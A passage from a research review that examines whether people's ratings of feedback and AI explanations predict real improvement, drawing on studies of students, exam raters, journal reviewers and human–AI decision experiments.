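Students preferred the teacher's feedback, and the class that received it scored higher on the revised essay, but the class that received automated feedback scored higher on a later essay. Wang and Han suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested: students may have copied the teacher's corrections without understanding them, and the website's lists of synonyms may have enlarged the other class's vocabulary.

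The reversal is weaker than it appears from the scores. The class that received automated feedback started about one point ahead, so it improved by 1.8 points more than the teacher's class, not 2.8. Pigaiwang also scored all the essays, and students who had just received its feedback may have learned to write in ways that earn higher scores from it. The researchers could not randomly assign students to the two classes, and they don't report how good the drafts were before revision, so the teacher's class may have started that essay with an advantage.

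Still, the study shows why it matters which benefit a rating is supposed to predict. Learners rating feedback can recall the essay it helped them fix, but its effect on an essay they write later is much harder to notice. Similarly, evaluators may remember that a critique settled a difficult case without knowing whether it made them better at the next one.

### How students rated an AI tutor

The largest of these studies, *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 10,235 pieces of student code from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. When a submission failed a test, an AI tutor based on GPT-4 wrote feedback, and students could try again as often as they liked. The course used one version of the tutor in fall 2024 and a newer one in fall 2025, which first looked for likely misunderstandings from a list written by the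 instructors.

Students could rate each piece of feedback, but they did so for only about 38% of the sampled submissions. In the first semester, 274 of 681 students gave at least one rating, and in the second, 639 of 958 did. Because rating was voluntary, the ratings may not represent all students. Those who gave up on the feedback, or fixed their code and moved on, may have been less likely to rate it.

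The wording of the scale is another problem because it partly builds in a link between ratings and success. The top option was "helpful, all fixed" and the next was "helpful, not all fixed", so students reported what happened to their code as well as what they thought of the feedback. Niousha and colleagues reduced this problem by counting both options as "helpful".

Niousha and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each sentence of feedback had influenced the student's next edit and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly. Both measures were associated with higher ratings. Feedback in which every sentence influenced the next edit had about 1.5 times the odds of a "helpful" rating as feedback in which no sentence did. They conclude that students' ratings were more closely associated with what they did with the feedback than with its teaching quality.

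But neither students' behavior nor teaching quality predicted the ratings well. Pseudo-R², which measures how much better a model fits than one without any predictors, was 0.0047 for a model based on behavior, 0.0048 for one based on teaching quality, and 0.0064 for one combining the two. Almost all the variation in ratings came from something else, perhaps the difficulty of the problem, the student's prior knowledge, or their mood after a failed test.

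With the other measures held constant, students were less likely to call feedback helpful if it clearly identified their mistake, and more likely to do so if it offered guidance. This makes sense for someone who already knows that the code has failed and wants to fix it. An evaluator often needs the mistake identified instead, because a correct account of it may be enough to decide whether to accept the work. A critic trained on learners' ratings might therefore learn to offer next steps when an evaluator needs to know what is wrong.

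Successful edits were also a poor sign of learning. When the older tutor gave away the answer, students correctly applied 68% of the advice they used, compared with 51% when it did not. For the newer tutor, the figures were 79% and 53%. Niousha and colleagues think the students were probably copying. The study had no later test, so it cannot show whether the feedback students rated highly taught them anything.

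### Whether high ratings predict less improvement

No study that compared individual students found that the feedback they liked most helped them least, although some of these results could suggest it. Strijbos and colleagues, Huisman and colleagues, and Kaufman and Schunn all found no reliable relationship between students' ratings of feedback and their later performance. The negative coefficient for willingness to improve in Huisman's study comes closest to showing a reversal, but it could be due to chance.

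The reversals, in which better-rated feedback led to worse performance, appear only in comparisons between groups that received different feedback. In the Dresden experiment, elaborated feedback got better ratings than concise feedback but led to worse revisions of the same text. Feedback from a supposedly strong classmate also got better ratings but led to worse results on the next text. In Wang and Han's study, teacher feedback got better ratings and led to better revised essays, but to lower scores on a new essay. The follow-up by Berndt and colleagues found a difference in ratings but none in performance.

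As the hematocrit trial showed for patients and treatments, a relationship between groups can differ from the one between individuals. A company choosing between critics needs comparisons between groups, but these studies offer very few. One tested four versions of feedback, another tested the same four with half as many students, and a third compared one teacher with one website. They show that the feedback learners prefer can be worse, but not that it usually is. A company would therefore have no better evidence for choosing the critic with the lowest ratings than for choosing the one with the highest.

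The null results are also less conclusive than they look, because samples of 71 and 37 students could both miss a correlation of 0.2. If ratings did correlate with usefulness at 0.2, choosing the highest-rated of 16 critiques would still improve usefulness by about a third of a standard deviation under the simple model of selection. Noise in the outcome makes such a correlation harder to detect. Huisman and colleagues, for instance, subtracted a research assistant's grade for the draft from a teacher's grade for the final essay, so any disagreement between the graders counted as a change in the student's writing.

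*The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026) reports the discussions of 50 scholars who met in Germany in June 2025. The scholars noted a lack of evidence that students' perceptions of feedback predict whether they engage with it, perform better or develop skills. They also discussed recent studies in which students' opinions of feedback may have depended more on the credibility of its source than on its quality, much as Berndt's students responded to the label "strong".

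### Features of feedback that went with improvement

If a company can learn so little from ratings, it might assess the feedback itself, starting with its accuracy. He and Gao (2023), in *Explicating peer feedback quality and its impact on feedback implementation*, had two assistants score 5,606 comments that 110 Chinese graduate students had written on one another's English essays. Each comment got up to three points for accuracy (correctly addressing a real problem) and up to three for its potential to improve the essay.

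Accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether students acted on a comment, and each extra point for accuracy roughly doubled the odds that they would. Students adopted only 17.7% of the comments with the lowest total scores, but they also ignored 52.3% of the best comments and were most likely to adopt those of middling quality. He and Gao point out that the best comments often concern complex problems. The odds of students adopting a comment on argument or organization were about half those for a comment on grammar or wording. Judging feedback by the number of comments adopted would therefore undervalue some of the most important ones.

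The study measured uptake, not whether the essays improved. He and Gao cite earlier research in which feedback that matched the actual problems in a text led to better revisions. That supports accuracy as a cause of improvement, but accuracy alone is not enough. About half of the comments with full marks for accuracy got only one point for their potential to improve the essay, for example because they correctly pointed out something as minor as a missing capital letter.

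The evidence on specificity is more mixed. Meyer and colleagues cite several meta-analyses in which explanations, hints and worked examples helped learners more than being told whether an answer was right or what the right answer was. Huisman and colleagues cite a secondary-school study by Gielen and colleagues (2010), which found that feedback with reasons could raise later performance. The Dresden experiment found the opposite for detailed feedback, at least while students were using it.

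An online experiment by Benoît, Perry and Reuben (2026), in *Performance-Feedback*, also supports giving specific advice. Participants in the United Kingdom each wrote a short essay about a picture, and ten other participants graded it from 1 to 5. Each writer saw written comments from one randomly chosen grader, but no grades. In one version of the experiment, writers could then revise the essay and have it graded again. Feedback improved the essays, and they improved more when the comments gave more concrete advice. However, the experiment did not randomize how much concrete advice writers received, and some essays may have been easier to give such advice on.

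In the experiment, people also softened their criticism when the writer would read it. On average, comments written for the writer of an essay graded 2 were about as positive as confidential comments on an essay graded 3. Writers generally allowed for this and moved their estimate of their own grade toward the hidden grade, though not far enough, so tone misled them less than one might expect. Benoît and colleagues studied comments from people, and readers may be worse at correcting for the tone of an AI whose habits they don't know.

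More feedback is not necessarily better. In *Understanding the Difference Between Self-Feedback and Peer Feedback*, Lu, Zhu and Cheong (2021) asked 116 students in Hong Kong to write an abstract for a research article, comment on their own draft and a partner's, and then revise. Students tended to improve more when the comments were more varied (such as a mix of praise, problems and solutions) and when they acted on more of them. They tended to improve less when there were more comments, with a standardized coefficient of −0.24 for both their partner's comments and their own.

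This negative effect appears only after statistical adjustment. Without it, the number of comments had almost no correlation with improvement (−0.02 for a partner's comments and −0.11 for a student's own). The adjusted figure compares students who acted on the same number of comments, so those who received more also left more unused. Lu and colleagues suggest that a long list may distract people from the comments that matter, but a long list may also contain more comments that nobody could use. The regression also did not account for the quality of the first draft, and weak drafts attract more criticism and leave more room to improve.

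Writing feedback may teach people more than reading it. Yang and Schunn (2026), in *Beyond small gains*, examined 12 university assignments from an online peer-review system. In six, students who wrote more feedback improved clearly more on the next assignment than students who wrote less. The link was weak in the other six. Yang and Schunn then coded about 600 long comments. Requests for clarification, suggested improvements and direct revisions to the content were more common in the assignments with a strong link, while comments about grammar, wording and formatting were more common in the others.

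The two sets of assignments did not differ significantly in the number of comments about content, so Yang and Schunn concluded that specificity mattered more than topic alone. They found this correlation across 12 assignments that they chose because the links were unusually strong or weak, so the kind of comment may not have caused the difference. If it did, an evaluator who only reads an AI's objections may miss some of the practice of finding and explaining faults.

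## Examiners and journal reviewers who receive feedback on their judgments

Exam boards and journals gave their evaluators feedback long before AI could write it. Most of this feedback concerns past judgments, but it goes to evaluators rather than learners, and researchers can check whether the evaluators judge the next batch of work better.

### Feedback that examiners valued

In 2011 the language-testing researcher Ute Knoch studied examiners of spoken English who received individual feedback on their marking. *Examiner training* (Crossley, Groves and colleagues, 2019) reports that these examiners valued the feedback but did not change how they marked.

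Crossley and colleagues asked 17 experienced examiners for a surgeons' exam to think aloud as they read charts comparing their scores with their peers' scores. Almost all welcomed the feedback in principle, but many misread it. Some focused on one alarming detail, such as a dot outside a box that seemed to make them an "outlier", and ignored the rest. One thought he had received the wrong feedback and never resolved the question. Some examiners accepted that they might need to change, and they planned to fit the new information into their existing way of judging. The charts were hard to interpret, and clearer ones might have produced different reactions. The study didn't measure how the examiners marked afterwards.

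In *Engaging clinical examiners with structured feedback to enhance assessment practices*, Wong, Moni and colleagues (2022) sent similar charts to 141 clinicians who examined final-year medical students, and later interviewed 12 of them. All but one of the 12 found the feedback useful, often because it reassured them that their marking was in line with everyone else's. Such reassurance can be valuable, but it gives an examiner no reason to mark differently. A high usefulness rating may therefore mean that the examiner's marking needed no correction, or that the examiner didn't notice what needed correcting. Wong and colleagues list examiners' confidence in their own marking as one of the barriers to improvement.

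### Why agreement is not accuracy

Many studies of examiners measure how closely they agree with one another, because nobody knows the correct mark for an essay or a spoken answer. This measure can make feedback look successful even when the marks have become less reliable overall. According to Crossley and colleagues, this happened in a 2005 study by Elder and colleagues of a written English test, where individual feedback reduced the differences between raters but also reduced how far apart they placed the candidates.

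For exam marks, reliability is:

reliability = candidate variance / (candidate variance + rater variance)

Suppose candidates' marks have a variance of 9 and disagreement between raters adds 3, so reliability is 9/12, or 0.75. If feedback reduces the rater variance to 2 but also reduces the candidate variance to 4, reliability falls to 4/6, or about 0.67. These numbers are invented, but Elder and colleagues found the same pattern.

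Raters who learn that their marks are out of line may start to avoid very high and very low marks, since a middling mark is rarely far from a colleague's. Eckes, in *Rater effects*, uses the term "restriction of range" for marks that bunch in a narrow part of the scale. But in a 2017 study by Roberts and colleagues, which Crossley and colleagues also describe, feedback led medical students who assessed one another to use a wider range of marks. It also led them to disagree more, so reliability hardly changed.

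Even high reliability would not guarantee correct marks. In this invented example, two examiners each give four scripts marks out of ten, before and after receiving feedback meant to make them agree.

| Script | Correct mark | Examiner A before | Examiner B before | Both examiners after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

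Before the feedback, the examiners differ by two points on every script, but each is only one point from the correct mark and both rank the scripts correctly. Afterwards they agree perfectly, but they are off by two points on average and can't tell the best script from the worst. Disagreement shows that at least one examiner is wrong, so very low agreement rules out high accuracy. High agreement is much weaker evidence that examiners are accurate, because they can make the same mistake.

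McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, ran an experiment on frame-of-reference training, which teaches people who rate others' performance a common standard for good and bad performance and then has them practice. The lessons about the standard made raters agree more but did not make them more accurate than a control group, so an employer who measured only agreement would have thought the lessons worked. Practice did improve accuracy, and it helped more when raters received feedback on their practice ratings.

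### Experiments that compared scores with a correct answer

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organization behind the TOEFL and GRE exams, has tried to make feedback part of its raters' everyday work. *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) reports two experiments with newly trained raters. One group scored responses without feedback. The others received immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored, either as a written explanation of the correct score or as a structured form that identified the response's strengths and weaknesses. Feedback made raters more accurate, and the form worked at least as well as the written explanation.

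Attali also proposes a cheap way to supply this feedback. The scoring system picks some responses, collects scores and explanations from a group of raters, and then gives the same responses to the other raters with feedback based on the first group's answers. The weakness is that the first group's typical score counts as correct. If those raters all overrate long essays, the feedback will teach the others to do so too.

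Raters had already told ETS that they wanted feedback much like this. In *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback*, Wendler, Leusner and colleagues (2019) surveyed 36 experienced raters by telephone. The raters said that feedback on their accuracy had to be immediate and concise, and had to explain why a score was wrong. Those with less experience wanted it more often. The survey did not test whether such feedback improved their scoring. But Attali's results suggest that evaluators can have sound general ideas about what helps them, even if they can't tell whether a particular piece of feedback helped. His experiments don't show which feature mattered, because both kinds of feedback were immediate and explained the score.

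The raters in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, by Huang and Chen (2022), were even less experienced. The study randomly assigned 93 native Chinese speakers who had never rated before to receive individual feedback once, twice or not at all. Both feedback groups were less extreme in their severity or leniency than the control group, and raters who received feedback twice were more consistent than those who received it once. Some of the benefit lasted, with the twice-feedback group keeping its improvement in severity and the once-feedback group keeping its improvement in consistency. The study estimated each rater's severity and consistency with a statistical model based on the pattern of everyone's scores. However, raters can do well on both measures and still share a bias, so the results are better evidence of agreement than of accuracy.

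An older experiment, *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback* (Cesare and Dickinson, 1995), found no benefit from practice and feedback. The researchers gave 99 students frame-of-reference training, training in which an expert reasoned aloud, or only basic instructions, along with zero, one or three practice trials. The students then watched videotaped role-plays of interviews with employees and rated each performance on problem analysis, problem solution and sensitivity. The researchers compared these ratings with target scores prepared in advance.

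Frame-of-reference training produced the most accurate ratings, but extra practice trials did not improve them. This conflicts with McCusker and Hauenstein's results, though a difference between the experiments could explain it. In the 1995 study, students given only basic instructions practiced without seeing the target scores, so the comparison between amounts of practice mixed students who got feedback with students who didn't. Students in the two trained groups saw target scores even with no practice trials, because the trainers discussed a demonstration tape with them. Each of the nine combinations of training and practice also had only 11 students, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from practice.

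### Teachers who saw the experts' scores

*Feedback on teachers' text assessment* is the clearest test of simple feedback on accuracy. In this experiment, 181 student teachers and 114 experienced teachers each marked ten newspaper-style articles by German eighth-graders. One group saw a bar chart after each of the first five texts, comparing their scores with those of trained experts. Another group saw a single chart of average scores after the fifth text, and a control group saw no charts. The researchers compared everyone's scores for the last five texts with the experts' scores.

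Neither kind of feedback made the teachers more accurate. Those who saw five charts matched the experts' score for overall quality slightly less often than the other groups. The researchers advise against treating this as evidence of harm, because the other measures of accuracy didn't show the same pattern. Feedback did increase teachers' interest in the task, by almost 0.3 points on a six-point scale compared with the control group.

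The study reports effect sizes of 0.71 standard deviations for the gain in interest and 0.15 for the drop in exact matches, but its significance tests imply about 0.35 and 0.3. The interest questions asked whether teachers enjoyed the task and expected to do it well, not whether the feedback helped. Even so, the results show that feedback can make judging more engaging without making it more accurate.

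The feedback may have failed partly because it suggested to teachers that they were already scoring well. They had detailed scoring guides, and their average scores were already fairly close to the experts', so the charts often showed only small gaps. But they could still have improved a lot on individual texts. The charts showed what the experts had decided but not why, and five comparisons may be too few, since some training programs for professional raters use more than 50. The experiment was designed to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

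The study took its correct scores from texts on which two experts had agreed. Across the wider collection of texts, pairs of experts gave the same score for overall quality only 52% of the time, even after several days of training. Using texts with agreed scores makes those scores more trustworthy, but agreement between two people doesn't guarantee that a score is right.

### Feedback to journal reviewers

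Journals that try to train reviewers have the same problem, since nobody can say with certainty what a good review of a given paper should contain. The best-known trials took place at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where editors routinely rate every review from 1 to 5. In *Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews*, Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher (2002) randomly assigned reviewers to receive written feedback from editors or only the journal's usual material, which included the other reviewers' reports and the editor's decision letter. In the first trial, editors gave brief feedback to low-rated reviewers, and in the second they gave longer, more supportive feedback to average reviewers.

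In *Effect of structured workshop training on subsequent performance of journal peer reviewers* (Callaham and Schriger, 2002), 25 volunteer reviewers practiced on a sample manuscript and then spent four hours discussing its flaws, their own reviews and what the journal expected. The researchers compared them with 25 similar reviewers who had not attended the workshop.

| Help for reviewers | Reviewers analyzed | Change in rating with help | Change in rating without |
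|---|---|---|---|
| Brief written feedback | 35 | −0.13 | +0.16 |
| Longer written feedback | 95 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Workshop | 50 | +0.10 | +0.11 |

None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. Yet 81% of those who evaluated the workshop called it very helpful, and the other 19% called it somewhat helpful. All of them expected to write better reviews, and 85% expected higher ratings from editors. They had volunteered, so they were probably keener than most, which should have favored the workshop. In a second study, the journal pressed 75 average reviewers to attend, but only 12 came. Most scored higher on a test at the end of the workshop than at the beginning, but their later reviews were no better than those of the control group.

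More personal help didn't measurably improve reviews either. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, paired new reviewers with some of the journal's best reviewers, who were reviewing the same manuscripts. The 24 reviewers with mentors averaged 3.5 for their reviews, and the 22 without averaged 3.4. With so few people, the true difference could have been anywhere from 0.4 points in favor of those without mentors to 0.6 points in favor of those with them.

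A serious weakness of all these trials is that they used one kind of perceived usefulness to test another, since the editors' scores measured how useful a review was to the editor and the authors. Goldberg and colleagues' padded reviews show how easily length affects such scores. A reviewer who learned to find more errors but wrote shorter reports might not have scored higher.

The few results based on known errors look slightly better. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, summarizes ten randomized trials in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023). In one trial with 418 reviewers, those who received training found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors, compared with 2.7 for those who didn't. The effect on ratings of review quality, also in a group of 418 reviewers, was only 0.13 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. The gain in finding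 errors is real but modest, since trained reviewers still missed almost two thirds of them. It also may not last. Houry and colleagues describe a self-teaching package at another journal whose small benefit for spotting errors disappeared after six months.

### When reviewers rated two kinds of feedback

*Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) describes a Norwegian trial that measured both reviewers' opinions of their feedback and its effects. The 42 reviewers scored health projects for a charitable foundation. Each reviewer in one group received two individual reports comparing their scoring with the whole committee's. The second report arrived while they could still revise their scores. The other group received a single general report about the committee's scores.

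| | Individual reports | General report |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (out of 5) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Would want the feedback again | 94% | 80% |
| Average gap between two reviewers' scores, 2017 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Average gap between two reviewers' scores, 2018 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The gap, measured on a ten-point scale, shrank by about the same amount in both groups. The small difference in usefulness ratings could be due to chance, so in this comparison the reviewers' opinions were consistent with the results. Most reviewers in both groups said they would want the feedback again, but the trial can't show that either kind helped because it had no group without feedback. Reviewers may have agreed more in 2018 because they had another year of experience.

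Reviewers with the general report also became more likely to agree on whether a proposal was eligible for funding, while those with individual reports did not. Hesselberg and colleagues have no plausible explanation for this and suspect it is an artifact. The individual reports showed reviewers that their scores were higher or lower than average, but not which proposals they had misjudged.

### What separated the successes from the failures

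Feedback must include a credible right answer to improve accuracy, because evaluators who learn only that they differ from their peers can't tell who is wrong. The ETS raters saw a correct score, while the surgeons and grant reviewers saw only comparisons with colleagues. But a right answer is not enough by itself, since the German teachers saw expert scores and didn't improve.

The results may differ because only some of the feedback explained the answer. The teachers saw two bars of different heights, while Attali's raters learned what was good and bad about the response. *Feedback on teachers' text assessment* also describes a 2020 study by Choi and Wolfe in which raters compared their scores with experts' over several days. They became more accurate, and improved more if they also discussed the feedback with a mentor. Frame-of-reference training, which succeeded in 1995, also included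 hours of discussion about why a performance deserved its score. However, the journal's workshop and mentoring included plenty of explanation and produced no measured improvement, although editors' ratings may have been too crude to show one.

Timing probably matters too, but the evidence is weaker. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites Knoch's 2011 study in advising that raters get feedback immediately after rating. Houry and colleagues suspect that feedback to journal reviewers fails because it arrives long after they have finished thinking about the paper and gives them little chance to practice. Some conferences now avoid the delay by giving reviewers AI feedback on their draft reviews. But immediate feedback doesn't always help. One group of German teachers saw the experts' scores right after each text and did no better than the others.

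Results conflict on whether repeating feedback helps. Huang and Chen's beginners became more consistent after a second round, but Cesare and Dickinson found no gain from extra trials. They also cite a 1986 study by McIntyre in which practice with feedback made people more accurate at observing behavior, but two trials were no better than one. Repetition may help only while each round reveals a mistake the evaluator hasn't already corrected.

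Experience is another plausible cause. The clearest gains were among people who had just learned to rate, and experienced examiners are often reluctant to give up their habits. A 2008 study cited by Crossley and colleagues found that feedback made only some examiners of UK school-leaving exams more consistent. However, new reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* didn't benefit from mentoring, and the German experiment found no effect on accuracy even after adjusting for teachers' experience. No experiment varied all these conditions separately, so a combination of them may explain the successful results.

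A company that pays people to check AI answers could combine the most promising conditions by mixing items with known answers into the raters' normal work and explaining each mistake immediately. It could also give no feedback on some of these items and use them to measure whether raters are becoming more accurate, instead of asking raters whether they feel more accurate.

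## Experiments that measured both the rating and the benefit of AI explanations

Examiners usually get feedback after they have given a mark, but an evaluator who works with an AI can get help while still deciding. In most studies of this kind of help, people see an AI's answer with an explanation. Unlike critiques, explanations usually argue for an answer, but readers of both must decide whether to believe the AI's reasoning. Several experiments have asked people to rate such explanations and tested whether the explanations improved their decisions.

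### Preferred explanations and the AI's mistakes

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, set to be right 75% of the time, recommended an answer and explained it in one of two ways. "Deductive" explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognized. "Inductive" explanations showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar, and people had to draw their own conclusions. In the main group, 65 people judged 12 meals with each kind of explanation.

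| | Ingredient lists | Similar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness (out of 5) | 3.92 | 3.65 |
| Participants who found this kind more helpful | 68% | 32% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Most participants also trusted the AI more when it showed ingredient lists, and preferred that version overall. Yet they caught more of the AI's mistakes when it showed photographs. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error people could notice by comparing the pictures.

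The two kinds of explanation did not differ detectably in overall accuracy. Weighted by how often the AI was right, accuracy was about 74% with photographs and 73% with ingredient lists. If both gaps in the table are real, ingredient lists would be better when the AI is right more than about 83% of the time. Participants therefore preferred ingredient lists, which were worse at exposing errors but not clearly worse overall.

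Participants' ratings did match their accuracy in a broader comparison. People who saw either kind of explanation found the AI more helpful than people who saw only its recommendations (3.78 compared with 3.26) and were more accurate (74% compared with 68%). Because the AI was simulated, these results concern human judgment more than the AI systems of 2020. But a current model would rarely confuse churros with fries, and example photographs might be less effective at exposing its subtler errors.

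The preference also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision instead of judging the meal themselves, and 62% preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that predicting the AI's decision forces people to study its explanations, while people making their own decisions can skim them. If so, workers paid to grade critiques may prefer different ones from the evaluators who use them.

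Two other studies had similar results. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found that people were most satisfied with explanations that stated a rule and least satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the AI's prediction. Yet the counterfactual explanations may have improved performance more. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others in which the most beneficial design got the least favorable ratings. All three studies compare only a few explanation types, so they show that the preferred type can be the less useful one, but not how often that happens.

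### Ratings of individual explanations

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether people could tell a good explanation from a bad one of the same type. The study used 32 undergraduates and two small models, one that classified movie reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The students guessed how a model would respond to an altered version of a review or personal record, then read an explanation of its response to the original and guessed again. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation revealed the model's reasons.

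Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted correct guesses, but they caution that they had not shown that there was no link. An explanation rated 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes. Both ranges are centered slightly above zero and include an effect of 3 points per step, which would add up to 18 points over the whole scale. The analysis also used accuracy after the explanation, not the improvement in accuracy, so easy cases may have affected the result.

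Across the same study's five explanation methods, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.5 between a method's rating and the improvement it produced, for both reviews and incomes. This correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only five averages, and most of the improvements had margins of error of about 10 points. The best-rated method for incomes was LIME, which lists the features that most influenced a prediction, and it raised accuracy by 11 points. A combination of several methods was rated second but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. LIME's success is also weak evidence about explanations written by current language models.

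A larger experiment did use language models. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people solve math and trivia questions by following step-by-step, model-written plans. Participants first saw two plans and chose the one they expected to help more. They then received one of the two at random, regardless of their choice. The researchers gave each plan a single score based on its users' accuracy and speed, adjusted for their skill.

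People's preferences identified the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, when guessing would have achieved 50%. If preferences and helpfulness both follow bell curves, as in the simple model of selection, this share depends on their correlation ρ:

share identified correctly = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

A share of 63% would mean a correlation of about 0.4, so the observed correlation was lower. It could still be high enough to make selection by preference worthwhile. Each plan was also used only about seven times on average, which made the helpfulness scores noisy and pulled the share toward 50%.

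In the same study, however, participants did about equally well with plans they had personally preferred and plans they had rejected. They tended to prefer short plans and plans that resembled the question, but neither feature predicted which plan would help. Conference reviewers, by contrast, gave padded reviews higher ratings. People who have to carry out every step may value brevity more than people who only grade a text, so length could bias the two groups' ratings in opposite directions.

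Participants in that study chose before they had used a plan, whereas *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* collected ratings after participants had used the explanations. Its participants judged whether an AI had correctly answered difficult math, physics and chemistry problems, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The correlations below were calculated from the study's percentages and compare individual responses within each group.

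| Explanation | Responses rating it helpful | Accuracy when rated helpful | Accuracy when not | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 59.6% | 50.0% | 0.07 |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 64.0% | 50.9% | 0.12 |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 64.0% | 57.0% | 58.3% | −0.01 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 56.5% | 55.8% | 66.7% | −0.11 |

When participants called the AI's full reasoning helpful, they accepted its answer 87% of the time, although the figures imply that it was right in only about 55% of those cases. When they called the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and about 44% were right. The AI was therefore slightly more likely to be right when participants called its reasoning helpful, but their trust increased far more than that difference justified. When shown arguments for and against instead, they accepted only 60% of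 the answers whose explanations they found helpful.

All four correlations are small enough to be due to chance. Across the four kinds of explanation, the correlation between the share of helpful ratings and overall accuracy was about −0.1, but overall accuracy ranged only from 56% to 60%, so there was little variation to predict.

The choice of questions can also make the relationship between rating and benefit negative. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an AI's answer without an explanation or sources rated wrong answers as more actionable than right ones (2.91 compared with 2.56). They were also more confident after wrong answers, although their accuracy was 22%, compared with 67% after right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, and they attribute the reversal to that choice. The reversal may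 still matter for companies that send human raters only the most deceptive cases.

### Longer and more persuasive explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of AI explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 179 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, each with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement of how sure the AI was. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, which measures their confidence in the AI rather than how helpful they found the explanation.

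Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that someone gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. The AI systems' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so the systems had useful information that their explanations did not convey.

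Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed the responses, keeping only cases where the wording matched the system's internal confidence. In these cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could recognize a doubtful answer without knowing the correct one. This matters less for an evaluator who only has to accept or reject a piece of work.

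In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict students' results or adults' incomes with help from GPT-4o. Some saw only its prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, all similar in length. No kind of explanation detectably changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction, and this increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

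Two small studies compared the same people before and after they saw explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people worked on visual puzzles and saw the AI's help in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% without raising their confidence. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

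These results come from several generations of language models, so they probably reflect how people read explanations more than the weaknesses of any one model. But all the models tested are weaker than today's best, which might write explanations that are more useful or harder to doubt.

### When the preferred explanation helped more

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They randomly assigned 80 people to see ChatGPT-5's answer alone, with the AI's explanation, with an expert's explanation, or with the AI's estimated probability for each option. They chose questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time. Participants rated the AI's explanations highest for understanding, clarity and trust, and these explanations also led to the best decisions.

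| Help shown with the AI's answer | Understanding (out of 5) | Accuracy | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's explanation | 4.40 | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 3.85 | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 3.26 | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| None | not reported | 48.5% | 27.5% |

The AI's explanations helped people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Participants who saw the explanations followed 89% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% among those who saw only the answers, and they also corrected more of its wrong ones. Each group had only 20 people, but a gain in accuracy this large was unlikely to be due to chance.

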